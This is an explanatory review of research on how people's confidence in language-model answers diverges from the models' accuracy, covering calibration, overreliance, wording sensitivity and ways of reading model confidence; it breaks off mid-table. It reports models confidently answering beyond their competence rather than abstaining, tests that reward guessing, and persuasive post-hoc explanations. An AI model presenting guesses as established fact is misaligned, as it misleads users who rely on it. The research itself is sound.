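# The gap between language models' reliability and people's confidence in them, and the effect of detailed explanations

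## What it means to trust a model more than it deserves

People now ask large language models, which are programs that write text in reply to text, about their health, their work and the law. A reader's confidence in an answer can differ greatly from the chance that it is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a multiple-choice question in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. The model gave option C a probability of 0.46, more than it gave any other option, so it answered C. The correct answer was A, but a person who read the model's explanation for C put the chance that C was right at 0.95.

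The figures come from a toy example that illustrates the researchers' method, not from a measurement. Steyvers and colleagues ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the probability it assigns to each option. They then prompt the model again to explain the most probable option. People see the question and the explanation, but not the model's probability, and estimate how likely the model is to be right. The researchers use *model confidence* for the probability the model assigns to its own answer being correct (0.46 here), and *human confidence* for the probability a person assigns to that answer being correct (0.95). A model confidence of 0.46 is well above the 0.25 that blind guessing among four options would give, but it still means the answer is more likely wrong than right.

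### How a model produces an answer

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A reader normally sees the chosen tokens but not the probabilities.

The model acquires this ability in *pre-training*. *RLP* (2025) describes the standard exercise as predicting the next word from the words before it. When a prediction is wrong, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of the connections in its network. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. Scaling up means using more weights, more text and more computation. Most past improvement came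 from scaling, but since early 2025 a growing share has come from training after pre-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

Pre-training teaches a model to continue text plausibly, which is different from answering a question. *Post-training* then trains the model to follow instructions and suit human preferences. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank the model's outputs and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The reward model then scores new text, and developers adjust the language model towards text that scores highly (*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, 2026). For mathematics and programming, developers can instead reward results that a computer has checked.

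Human preferences therefore shape models' answers, and people tend to prefer detail. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) observes that in open-ended question answering, raters typically score a thorough explanation with supporting evidence above a brief, vague reply. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes 2024 work by Singhal and colleagues in which rewarding chat models only for the length of their responses reproduced most of the improvement from training on human feedback. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that preferences of this kind may produce explanations more convincing than the answers deserve. This is a hypothesis, and readers often do want detail, but it would help explain why models sometimes write three paragraphs when one word would answer the question.

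*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that both training and testing reward models more for guessing than for admitting uncertainty. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average. An *avoidance*, meaning any response that does not answer the question (a refusal, an admission of ignorance or unusable text), earns nothing. If developers tune a model to such tests, it will tend to answer where a careful person might have declined, and the wording may not show that the answer is a guess.

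### Accuracy and reliability

*Accuracy* is the share of questions a model answers correctly. *Reliability* is how predictable its errors are to the people who use it. Suppose two models each answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly. The first gets all ten questions about medieval dates wrong, while the second gets ten unrelated questions wrong. Someone who has noticed the first model's weakness can check its answers about medieval dates and accept the rest. Someone using the second model must check all 100 answers or accept ten errors without knowing which they are.

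People look for such patterns whether or not a model has them. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan on how people judge what someone else knows. People naturally assume that a friend who is fussy about grammar also constructs sentences well, even if they have never asked. They form beliefs about language models in the same way, but the inference is riskier because a model's abilities are what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "jagged". The same system can excel on difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks, so a good answer to a hard question is weaker evidence that it will get the next, easier one right than it would be if a person had given it.

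Engineers use the word reliability more broadly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. They divide reliability into consistency from one run to the next, robustness to changed wording or conditions, predictability, and safety, meaning limits on the harm a failure does. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Reliability improved moderately on simulated customer-service work and barely at all on a set of general assistant tasks. These were the only two benchmarks, and each was run with one software set-up. Only the predictability measure comes close to the narrower sense of reliability, but it compares the agent's success with its own confidence rating and does not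 test whether a human user could have foreseen the failure.

### Trust, reliance and four possible outcomes

Trust is an attitude, while *reliance* is the act of using a model's answer. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) follow a common definition of trust as the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust and reliance are related, but one can change without the other. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, so a person in a hurry may use an answer they only half believe. Human confidence is narrower than trust because it concerns one answer and is expressed as a number that researchers can compare with the facts.

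Records of ordinary conversations can show some reliance on a model but not the belief behind it. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to label 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support for the answer or disputed it in 28.7% of these exchanges. In the rest, they continued without visibly objecting, though some may have checked elsewhere. The labels also don't record whether the answers were right, so they can't show which acceptances were mistakes.

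Crossing the two facts, whether the answer is right and whether the person accepts it, gives four outcomes.

| | Person accepts the answer | Person rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance: the person loses a right answer |
| **Answer is wrong** | Overreliance: the person takes on an error | Appropriate rejection |

Ibrahim and colleagues recount a well-known example of *overreliance*, in which lawyers filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had made up. Underreliance leaves less evidence. People who have seen a program err may ignore its later, correct advice, a tendency that psychologists call algorithm aversion. Researchers have studied underreliance less, but *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that it can do as much harm.

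If more trust leads to more reliance, it moves cases from the right-hand column of the table to the left in both rows. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 answers right, and a person accepts 80 of the 100 without being able to tell right from wrong. On average, that person accepts 56 right answers and 24 wrong ones, and rejects 14 right and 6 wrong. The two appropriate cells, right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, hold 62 cases. If the person starts accepting everything, they hold 70, so the extra trust helps. With a model that gets only 40 of 100 right, the same change lowers the total from 44 to 40. Whether more trust helps depends on the model's accuracy and on how well the person picks which answers to accept.

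The table leaves out what the person thought beforehand. Someone who would have chosen C anyway was not misled by a model that also produced C. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on reliance. Ten judged people only by whether they followed right advice and refused wrong advice. Another ten also looked at whether people switched from their own first answer to a correct recommendation, or kept a correct first answer when the recommendation was wrong. This is a stronger test of judgement because it excludes coincidental agreement.

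Even people who reject a wrong answer may not find the right one. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, most of whom lacked expertise in the subjects, kept the model's answer in 82% of responses. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39% of those questions. These participants had little better to rely on than the model's answer, so the 82% alone does not show blind deference.

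### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can fail in two ways, one of which is poor calibration. Stated probabilities are *calibrated* when they match actual frequencies, so 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should turn out right. The model's 0.46 in the toy example was sound if 46 in every 100 answers that score 0.46 are correct, even though C was wrong. Calibration is a property of many judgements together, so one person's 0.95 on one question cannot prove that people are badly calibrated.

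*Discrimination* is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, regardless of how confident a person is on average. If a model is right 70% of the time, a person who gives every answer 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Another person might give 95% to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one. That person discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, because none of the answers given 90% are correct.

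The difference matters for any remedy. A warning that lowers everyone's confidence by the same amount could bring average confidence into line with the model's accuracy, but it wouldn't help readers tell which answers to check. Readers need discrimination to judge which answers to accept and which to reject.

Both properties apply to the model's confidence as well as to people's, so the two can be compared. The *calibration gap* is the amount by which people's confidence in a model's answers is less well calibrated than the model's own confidence. In an announcement from UC Irvine (2025), Mark Steyvers also describes a *discrimination gap*, the difference in how well people and models distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. A wide gap of either kind would mean that the model contains useful information about the answer that doesn't reach the reader.

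### Explanations, reasoning traces and summaries

A *post-hoc explanation* is a justification that a model writes after the answer has been chosen. The explanation in the toy example is post-hoc because the second prompt states the chosen option and asks the model to explain it, without mentioning the 0.46. Steyvers and colleagues conjecture that something similar happens in ordinary answers. They suggest that once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it, which makes the response sound assertive.

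A *reasoning trace* is the text a model writes while working towards its answer, and it can change that answer. Some chat products show users a summary instead of the full trace, and the summary can leave out false starts that would have shown a reader the answer was in doubt.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares how a model without reasoning and a reasoning model answered a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then matched that answer to each line, explaining that a white cube looks dark once it is in coffee. The reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before it settled on the correct answer, a coffee bean, but its text was less tidy than the explanation of the wrong answer. The reasoning trace is limited as evidence,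 however, because exported reasoning text does not reveal the computation inside the model, as Biswas and Lin caution.

### The two questions to answer

Whether people overrate language models, meaning that their confidence exceeds the models' accuracy, is a separate question from whether explanations cause them to do so. The toy example cannot answer the second question, even as an illustration, because it includes nobody who saw option C without the explanation. Such a person might have given 0.95 to the letter alone because of the model's reputation.

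Testing whether explanations make people trust a model too much requires an experiment in which people judge the same answers with and without an explanation. The experimenters must measure discrimination, or how well people's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as well as average confidence, because an explanation that raised confidence only in right answers would help readers.

Researchers first need to find out where the model fails, whether users could have foreseen the failures, and how confident the model was in each answer. They can then compare people's confidence with the model's accuracy, and vary the explanations and reasoning traces that people see. If explanations do raise confidence without improving judgement, the next step is to find out why. One possible cause is the halo effect, the tendency to let an impression of one quality affect the judgement of unrelated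 qualities. To find a remedy, researchers also need to know when people catch a model's errors despite a persuasive explanation, and which changes to the model or its presentation bring people's confidence closer to what the answers deserve.

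## Finding where a model fails, and whether larger models fail less predictably

To learn whether users could have foreseen a model's failures, researchers need a record of where it fails and an estimate of where people would expect it to fail. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compiled both for 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. They concluded that larger, post-trained models answered more questions correctly, but there was still no range of difficulty in which errors were unlikely.

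Their opening example is addition. Early models failed even at 20 + 183, so nobody used them as calculators. Later models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, yet one might fail at "Add 3913 and 92" and succeed when the user typed "3913 + 92 =". The later models are far more accurate, but they make errors in sums that a user would not think to check.

### The procedure

The researchers tested ten models from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from BLOOM, an open project by the BigScience collaboration. Seventeen were base models, which had only been pre-trained, and fifteen were post-trained. The LLaMA and BLOOM models included nine exact pairs of a base model and its post-trained version, which helped the researchers separate the effect of post-training from that of size.

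They wrote or collected questions for five benchmarks and chose a measure of difficulty for each.

| Benchmark | Task | Measure of difficulty | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits | Number of carries | 3,142 |
| Anagram | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters | 1,570 |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | How little known the city is | 2,341 |
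| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Human ratings | 1,544 |
| Transforms | Reformat, extract or edit information | Length of the texts and how much has to change | 730 |

Carries and letters are different units, so the researchers converted every measure to a common scale. In their first human study, participants worked on some of the questions, and the researchers recorded the expected and actual difficulty. They kept the measures that best tracked expected difficulty and fitted a curve that converts each into a score from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), which reuses the human data, reports a sample of 189 residents of the United States and Britain, aged 19 to 78, and uses 401 questions.

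Adding 24427 and 7120 scores 35 on this scale, unscrambling "ngiotuq" scores 50, and naming the largest city within 27 km of Toronto scores 92. The scores are estimates from a sample of mostly non-experts, and small differences between them mean little. They measure how difficult people expect a task to be for other people, not for a model. The study assumes that users judge a model by the same standard, which is plausible given the research by Vafa and colleagues described earlier.

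The researchers asked the models each question in 15 wordings, taken from or modelled on textbooks, exams, scientific papers and the internet. They set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, to zero. The models gave about 4.2 million responses, too many to grade by hand, so the researchers wrote scripts to sort them into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

With three categories, the researchers could also measure prudence, their term for how often a model avoided saying something false, either by being right or by not answering.

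Three kinds of indicator summarise each model, and each indicator is calculated once for correctness and once for prudence. The simplest is a proportion, such as the percentage of correct responses.

*Difficulty concordance* is the degree to which a model succeeds on questions that people find easy and fails on those they find hard. A model that gets every question up to difficulty 50 right and every harder one wrong has perfect concordance. A model that gets half the questions right at every level could have the same accuracy, but its users couldn't use difficulty to decide which answers to check.

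*Prompting stability* is the probability that a response stays in the same category when the wording changes. The researchers start from a question and wording that produced a correct response, draw one of the 15 wordings at random, and find the probability that it also produces a correct response. They repeat this for responses that were not correct and average the two:

stability = ½ × [P(correct again | correct) + P(not correct again | not correct)]

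Suppose two models are both 50% accurate. The first gets half the questions right in every wording and the other half wrong in every wording, so it scores 1, the maximum. The second gets each question right in a random half of its wordings, so it scores 0.5, the minimum. The published indicator rescales this range to 0 to 100.

### Difficulty, avoidance and wording

Every model's accuracy fell as questions got harder for people, so people's sense of difficulty was a useful guide on average. But people could not rely on the models even for very easy questions, because the models failed on some of those too. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest difficulty level. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on medium and hard questions, and did not clearly improve on easy ones. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

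Avoidance shrank sharply from base to post-trained models and almost disappeared in GPT-4. Correct answers replaced some of it, and wrong answers replaced much of the rest. The share of wrong answers also rose considerably as base models grew, even without post-training. Zhou and colleagues call a model *ultracrepidarian* when it answers questions beyond its competence. They measure this as the number of incorrect responses divided by the total number of incorrect and avoidant responses, a ratio that increased greatly.

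Models made more errors as questions got harder, while their avoidance stayed roughly level or rose and then stalled. Models that avoided questions out of caution would avoid hard questions more often than easy ones, and with a few weak exceptions, these models did not.

Post-trained models were less sensitive to wording than base models, some of which could do easy tasks only when the researchers phrased the request in particular ways. But sensitivity varied with difficulty, and some wordings that reduced errors on hard questions increased them on easy ones. A user who settles on a phrasing because it worked for a hard problem may therefore get more wrong answers to easy ones.

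### Whether people caught the wrong answers

In the second human study, participants saw questions with models' responses and labelled each response correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The dangerous mistake is to label a wrong answer correct, because a wrong answer does less harm if the reader spots it.

Zhou and colleagues considered the model safe to use under human supervision only for easy additions and for anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, where this mistake was rare enough. Answers to both are easy to check. Someone who couldn't unscramble a word can still compare its letters with the ones given. By contrast, checking an answer about the largest city near Toronto takes a map and population figures.

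Participants could recognise hard questions, and the models made more errors on them, but participants did not reject more answers as the questions got harder. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as overreliance. It may also be that a non-expert faced with a graduate chemistry question can do little except judge whether the reply looks sensible, although participants could say they were unsure.

The article plots how often people accepted wrong answers against question difficulty for each benchmark, but it does not give an overall percentage or compare the rate between small and large models. It is good evidence that people miss many errors, even on questions they know to be hard, but not that they miss a larger share of a larger model's errors.

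### Whether the models became "less reliable"

The claim in the title depends a good deal on what one divides by. Suppose two models each respond to 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 60 |
| Avoidant | 60 | 2 |
| Incorrect | 20 | 38 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct | 25% | 95% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all answers given | 50% | 39% |

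B is much worse on ultracrepidarianism because it nearly always gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one. It also gives almost twice as many wrong answers in total. But the same 200 responses also show that a person who gets an answer from A has an even chance of being misled, compared with 39% for B.

One way to choose between the models is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an avoidance and −*k* for a wrong answer. For someone who accepts every answer, A scores 20 − 20*k* and B scores 60 − 38*k*. B is ahead until *k* passes 40/18, or about 2.2. By then both scores are negative, and the person would do better to use neither model. With these numbers, A's avoidance can make it the better choice for such a person only if they have to use one of the two. Other numbers could favour the avoidant model. If A had answered 20 questions correctly and only 2 incorrectly, it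 would overtake B once *k* passed about 1.1.

Zhou and colleagues report that when base models avoided a question, they tended to produce text that nobody could interpret as an answer. Such output is harmless because readers will not act on it, but it is not a sign of caution. Post-trained models avoided questions less often, and when they did, they were more likely to say that they did not know, which the researchers count as a positive, though inconsistent, trend. The decline in avoidance is therefore partly a decline in gibberish. The gibberish had protected users by accident, and training that penalises hedging did little to replace that protection with deliberate caution.

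A similar caution applies to difficulty concordance. Base models scored higher on it than post-trained ones when it was measured on correct answers, though the two groups differed little when it was measured on prudence. But a model can be predictable because it fails at nearly everything, as the early models did at addition, and knowing where its errors lie is no use if it has no successes to rely on.

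Under the definition of reliability used here, the 2024 results support a narrower claim than the paper's title. Accuracy and stability improved, but wrong answers replaced many non-answers, and the remaining errors were not confined to questions that people consider hard. The study excluded models that reason at length or use external tools, which Zhou and colleagues warn may behave differently.

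### Easy questions in 2026

Current models still make errors on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can handle without special knowledge. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Kelly and colleagues contrast such failures with work from the same period that includes formally verified mathematics on the Navier–Stokes problem. A user who has heard of the mathematics may not think to check a model's answers to easy questions.

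The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related prompts, they averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

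Random errors alone can produce a fall of this size, without a large hidden weakness. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will get four tries in a row right 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). If all its errors fell in a few families that it could never solve, its consistent score would stay near 97%. The observed average is much closer to 88.5%. Given several tries, the five models also succeeded at least once in every family, so there was no family that users could simply learn to avoid.

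Failures do follow a broad pattern. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. A user can therefore learn to double-check a model's answers about pictures, but still can't tell which picture it will misread.

Kelly and colleagues included an original prompt in their exam only if at least one of five models failed it in four tries and reviewers agreed that a failure would look absurd. The results therefore cannot show how often a model fails on easy requests in general. They do support a weaker form of the 2024 finding. Even the best models are not guaranteed to be free of errors on any range of elementary tasks, but they now rarely fail such tasks. The questions differ from those of 2024, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, failing 2% to 4% of prompts chosen because they trip models suggests greater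 reliability on easy tasks than failing more than 40% of the easiest questions on a general test.

Consistency also varied widely among the 18 models. The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent model and 80.1 for the least consistent, so results for the leading models are a poor guide to the cheaper ones that many products use.

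### The same question in other words

The 2024 finding on wording has held up best, and both parts of it have held. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions from four benchmarks without changing their meaning and gave them to 13 models. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly, but models often switched between right and wrong answers on individual questions, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23%.

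Both results can be true because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. When the questions are reworded, it gets ten of those wrong but correctly answers ten that it had missed. Its accuracy is still 80%, so comparing only the averages would not reveal that 20 of the 100 results changed.

Small average shifts are therefore weak evidence of stability. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tested 16 model configurations on original problems, versions with new numbers, and paraphrases. Only three of the 32 comparisons were statistically significant at the usual threshold, before any correction for the number of tests, and one or two would be expected by chance. In the largest of the three shifts, the score was 3.7 points higher on the paraphrases.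 These results suggest that the average score is a reasonable measure of the model, but someone checking a single calculation needs to know about the individual switches.

More accurate models tend to be more consistent. *FormInv* (2026), a study of how models handle restated mathematical theorems, found a near-perfect inverse correlation (−0.965) between accuracy and inconsistency across nine models. Yet Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, with an accuracy of 86%, answered half of its theorems inconsistently across equivalent restatements, which a person who saw only its accuracy would have no reason to suspect.

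Some of the switching is not random. *GSM-SEM* (2026) reworded school mathematics problems while keeping the intended calculation and answer, and models' scores fell. Models had more trouble with a phrase such as "twice the previous interval" than with the number itself. They made the same errors when asked again at temperature zero, which suggests that the phrase caused the errors, not random token sampling. A user who repeats such a question word for word may get the same wrong answer and take it as confirmation.

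Studies of this kind can overstate the problem if a rewording changes the meaning. In one group of *FormInv* paraphrases, faulty restatements inflated the apparent failure rate to 22.2%. In *GSM-SEM*, some variants improved results because they cleared up an ambiguity in the original question that had partly caused the first failure. Even a sound variant may test more than one skill. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work that a model may fail because it cannot do the underlying operation or because it has trouble with another skill the task requires.

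Faghih and colleagues found that models often got a question right in at least one of its wordings, which suggests that the models had the relevant knowledge but did not always retrieve it. When they had models paraphrase questions for themselves, performance partly recovered.

### Whether larger models are harder to predict

This evidence doesn't settle whether larger models' errors are less predictable. Several researchers from the 2024 study later addressed this directly by training a program to predict whether a model would answer each question correctly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) assembled 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The researchers wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and volume of work, and had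 a language model rate every question on each, from 0 to 5 or more. A classic puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth score measures how hard the answer is to guess.

For each of 15 models, the researchers then trained a standard statistical classifier to predict success or failure from these scores. The classifier's AUROC is the probability that it gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Here, AUROC measures the discrimination of the classifier, not of the model or a person.

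| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, familiar benchmarks | AUROC, unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2, 1 billion weights | 22% | 0.785 | 0.716 |
| LLaMA 3.1, 405 billion weights | 68% | 0.870 | 0.818 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.882 | 0.826 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion weights | 35% | 0.781 | 0.705 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32 billion weights | 75% | 0.841 | 0.703 |
| OpenAI o1 | 84% | 0.853 | 0.710 |

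On benchmarks the classifier had trained on, larger models were more predictable than smaller ones in both the LLaMA and DeepSeek families, contrary to the title of the 2024 paper. On unseen benchmarks, this advantage held for LLaMA but disappeared for the DeepSeek models, which reason at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, was more accurate than GPT-4o but harder to predict, especially on unseen benchmarks.

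Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute the weaker results for reasoning models mainly to the data. The benchmarks contain few questions hard enough for a strong model to get wrong, so the classifier has few failures from which to learn the model's limits. This explanation is reasonable, but the researchers had not yet tested it with harder questions. Training models to reason may instead make their errors harder to predict in new kinds of task.

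Some of the predictability also comes from the tests. According to the supplement to the *Nature* version, a classifier given only how unusual a question was, how much work it involved and how hard its answer was to guess reached 0.809 for GPT-4o on familiar benchmarks, compared with 0.882 with all 19 scores. Knowing whether a question is multiple-choice helps to predict success on an exam, but people rarely include answer options when they ask a chatbot their own questions.

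The larger difficulty is that the classifier has 19 ratings for every question and thousands of the model's past results, and a user has neither. The supplement cites an experiment by Carlini in which people predicted GPT-4's performance only marginally better than chance. A model's errors can thus follow a pattern that a program detects and people do not. This would reconcile the two studies, because in 2024 the researchers compared errors with a single scale of human expectation, and later they had a program find the combination of demands that fitted best. The supplement also summarises the 2024 paper as showing that human predictions become less reliable as systems become more capable. That goes beyond what the study measured, since its participants rated how difficult questions were for humans and judged finished answers.

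Because the classifier predicts only success or failure, these results don't show how often a model declines to answer. The pass rates in *Humanity's First Exam* don't show this either. The shift from avoiding questions to answering them wrongly is well established for models from 2020 to 2023. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests reward guessing, which gives some reason to expect the same shift in later models, but this incentive alone doesn't establish that it occurred.

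A different approach is to ask how much of a model's error is random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put each question to the same model at least 30 times. They changed the random seed each time and, on the multiple-choice tests, also the worked examples shown before the question. If a model picks the same wrong option every time, its error is *bias*. If it wanders between options, its error is *variance*. They split the total error accordingly,

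error = bias² + variance

and define *error-incoherence* as the variance summed over all questions, divided by the error summed over all questions. A value of 0 means that the errors are entirely consistent, and 1 means that they are entirely inconsistent.

Hägele and colleagues studied the effect of size by giving a general-knowledge test to the Qwen3 family of open models, which have up to 32 billion weights. They used the length of the largest model's reasoning as a stand-in for difficulty. Larger models had lower error at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the share of that error that was random fell as models got larger. On the hardest questions, it stayed constant or rose, though they describe the rise as noisy. Across all their experiments, they report that the effect of size depends on the task.

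The random share of a model's error can rise even when the amount of random error stays the same. Suppose a small model has a total error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and a larger model has a total error of 0.20, also with 0.10 of variance. The random share doubles from 25% to 50%, although the larger model is no more erratic and makes half the error. A user might have learned most of the small model's failures by experience, but half of the larger model's error follows no fixed pattern from one attempt to the next.

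The length of a model's reasoning was a stronger sign of inconsistency than the model's size. When the researchers split the responses to a single question into those with longer and shorter reasoning than usual, the longer group was substantially more inconsistent but about as accurate. Unusually long reasoning is therefore some indication that another attempt at the question would give a different result.

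For users, random errors are harder to foresee than systematic ones but easier to expose, because a second attempt may give a different answer. Hägele and colleagues tested the effect of repeated attempts using OpenAI's o4-mini on graduate-level science questions. When they averaged the probabilities from several attempts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, so averaging ten cut it to about a tenth, but the bias did not change. Asking again therefore doesn't expose a mistake that a model makes every time, because the answers are as consistent as correct ones would be.

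## Reading how sure a model is of its answer, and why its words do not show it

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of one of the researchers, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Each reply looks like a fact that someone has looked up, and a reader would have to compare them to see that the model was guessing.

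Researchers mainly use four methods to estimate a model's confidence, one of which is asking the question again. Their choice often depends on how much of the model's output the developer lets them see.

### Four ways to read model confidence

| Method | Procedure | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Ask a question with lettered options and read the probability of each letter | Token probabilities |
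| P(True) | Show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read the probability of "True" | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a percentage, or for a phrase such as "somewhat high" | Text only |
| Agreement | Ask the question several times and count how many answers match | Text only, but several runs |

To use token probabilities, a researcher looks at the point where the model is about to write its chosen letter. Suppose the probabilities there are 0.36 for A, 0.18 for B, 0.03 each for C and D, and 0.40 for everything else, such as the "Sure" that may begin a chat model's reply. The researcher discards everything else and divides each letter's probability by the letters' total of 0.60, which gives 0.60 for A and 0.30 for B.

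This works when each possible answer is a single token. In reply to an open question, a model can write "Washington" or "George Washington, the first US president", so the probability of one answer is split between two wordings. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, therefore expected calibrated probabilities only when the model could see the options. Reasoning causes a different problem. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, note that once a model has written that the answer should be C, that sentence strongly biases the probability of the letter C. That probability then mostly measures whether the model will repeat itself. Michael and colleagues also could not get usable token probabilities from DeepSeek's models or OpenAI's o3.

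Kadavath and colleagues used P(True) to extend the idea to open questions. They asked the model a question and recorded its answer. They then gave it a new prompt containing the question, the proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False, and read the probability it assigned to (A). Without worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Including examples improved calibration. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, though less so for long answers such as computer programs. For models of every size, answers from smaller models were easier to judge than answers from larger ones, perhaps because a capable model's mistakes are more plausible.

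Stated confidence is the only measure an ordinary user can get from a single reply, but it depends on how the user asks. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept two models' answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and asked for confidence in them in different but equivalent ways, such as requesting the probability that the answer was wrong. Compared with the first request, stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and it crossed an 80% threshold for 4% to 9% of the answers. A user who checks every answer below 80% would therefore check a somewhat different set after rewording the request.

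Agreement among repeated answers can indicate how sure a model is without relying on the model's description of itself. Meyer and colleagues drew three more answers to each question and recorded the share that matched the original. The share has only four possible values, so the scale is coarse, and it misses errors that a model makes every time. All three extra answers matched the original in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight.

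Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement between replies did, so a user who takes three matching replies as proof is relying on the weaker signal. The AUROC of stated confidence, here the probability that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, was 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement. These values are rough because each model made only eight or nine errors.

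### Measuring calibration

Researchers usually summarise calibration as the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. They sort answers into bins by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the differences, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to 60 answers and gets 48 of them right (80%). It assigns 60% confidence to another 40 answers and gets 28 right (70%). Each bin is off by 10 points, so the ECE is 0.10. Yet the model looks almost perfectly calibrated on average, with 78% confidence and 76% accuracy, because overconfidence in one bin cancels underconfidence in the other. A study should therefore report more than the two averages.

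### How well calibrated recent models are

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions, including trivia, school science, logic puzzles from a law-school admission test, and reading comprehension. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. This nine-point gap depends on the mix of questions. Models were overconfident on the logic puzzles, where accuracy averaged 58.6%, and when judging a set of answers, about half of which were deliberately false. On science and reading comprehension, every model except the smallest was underconfident.

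These sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers designed a test, *LifeEval*, that changes only the difficulty. They tell the model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the actual probability for any guess.

| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | Actual probability of being right |
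|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

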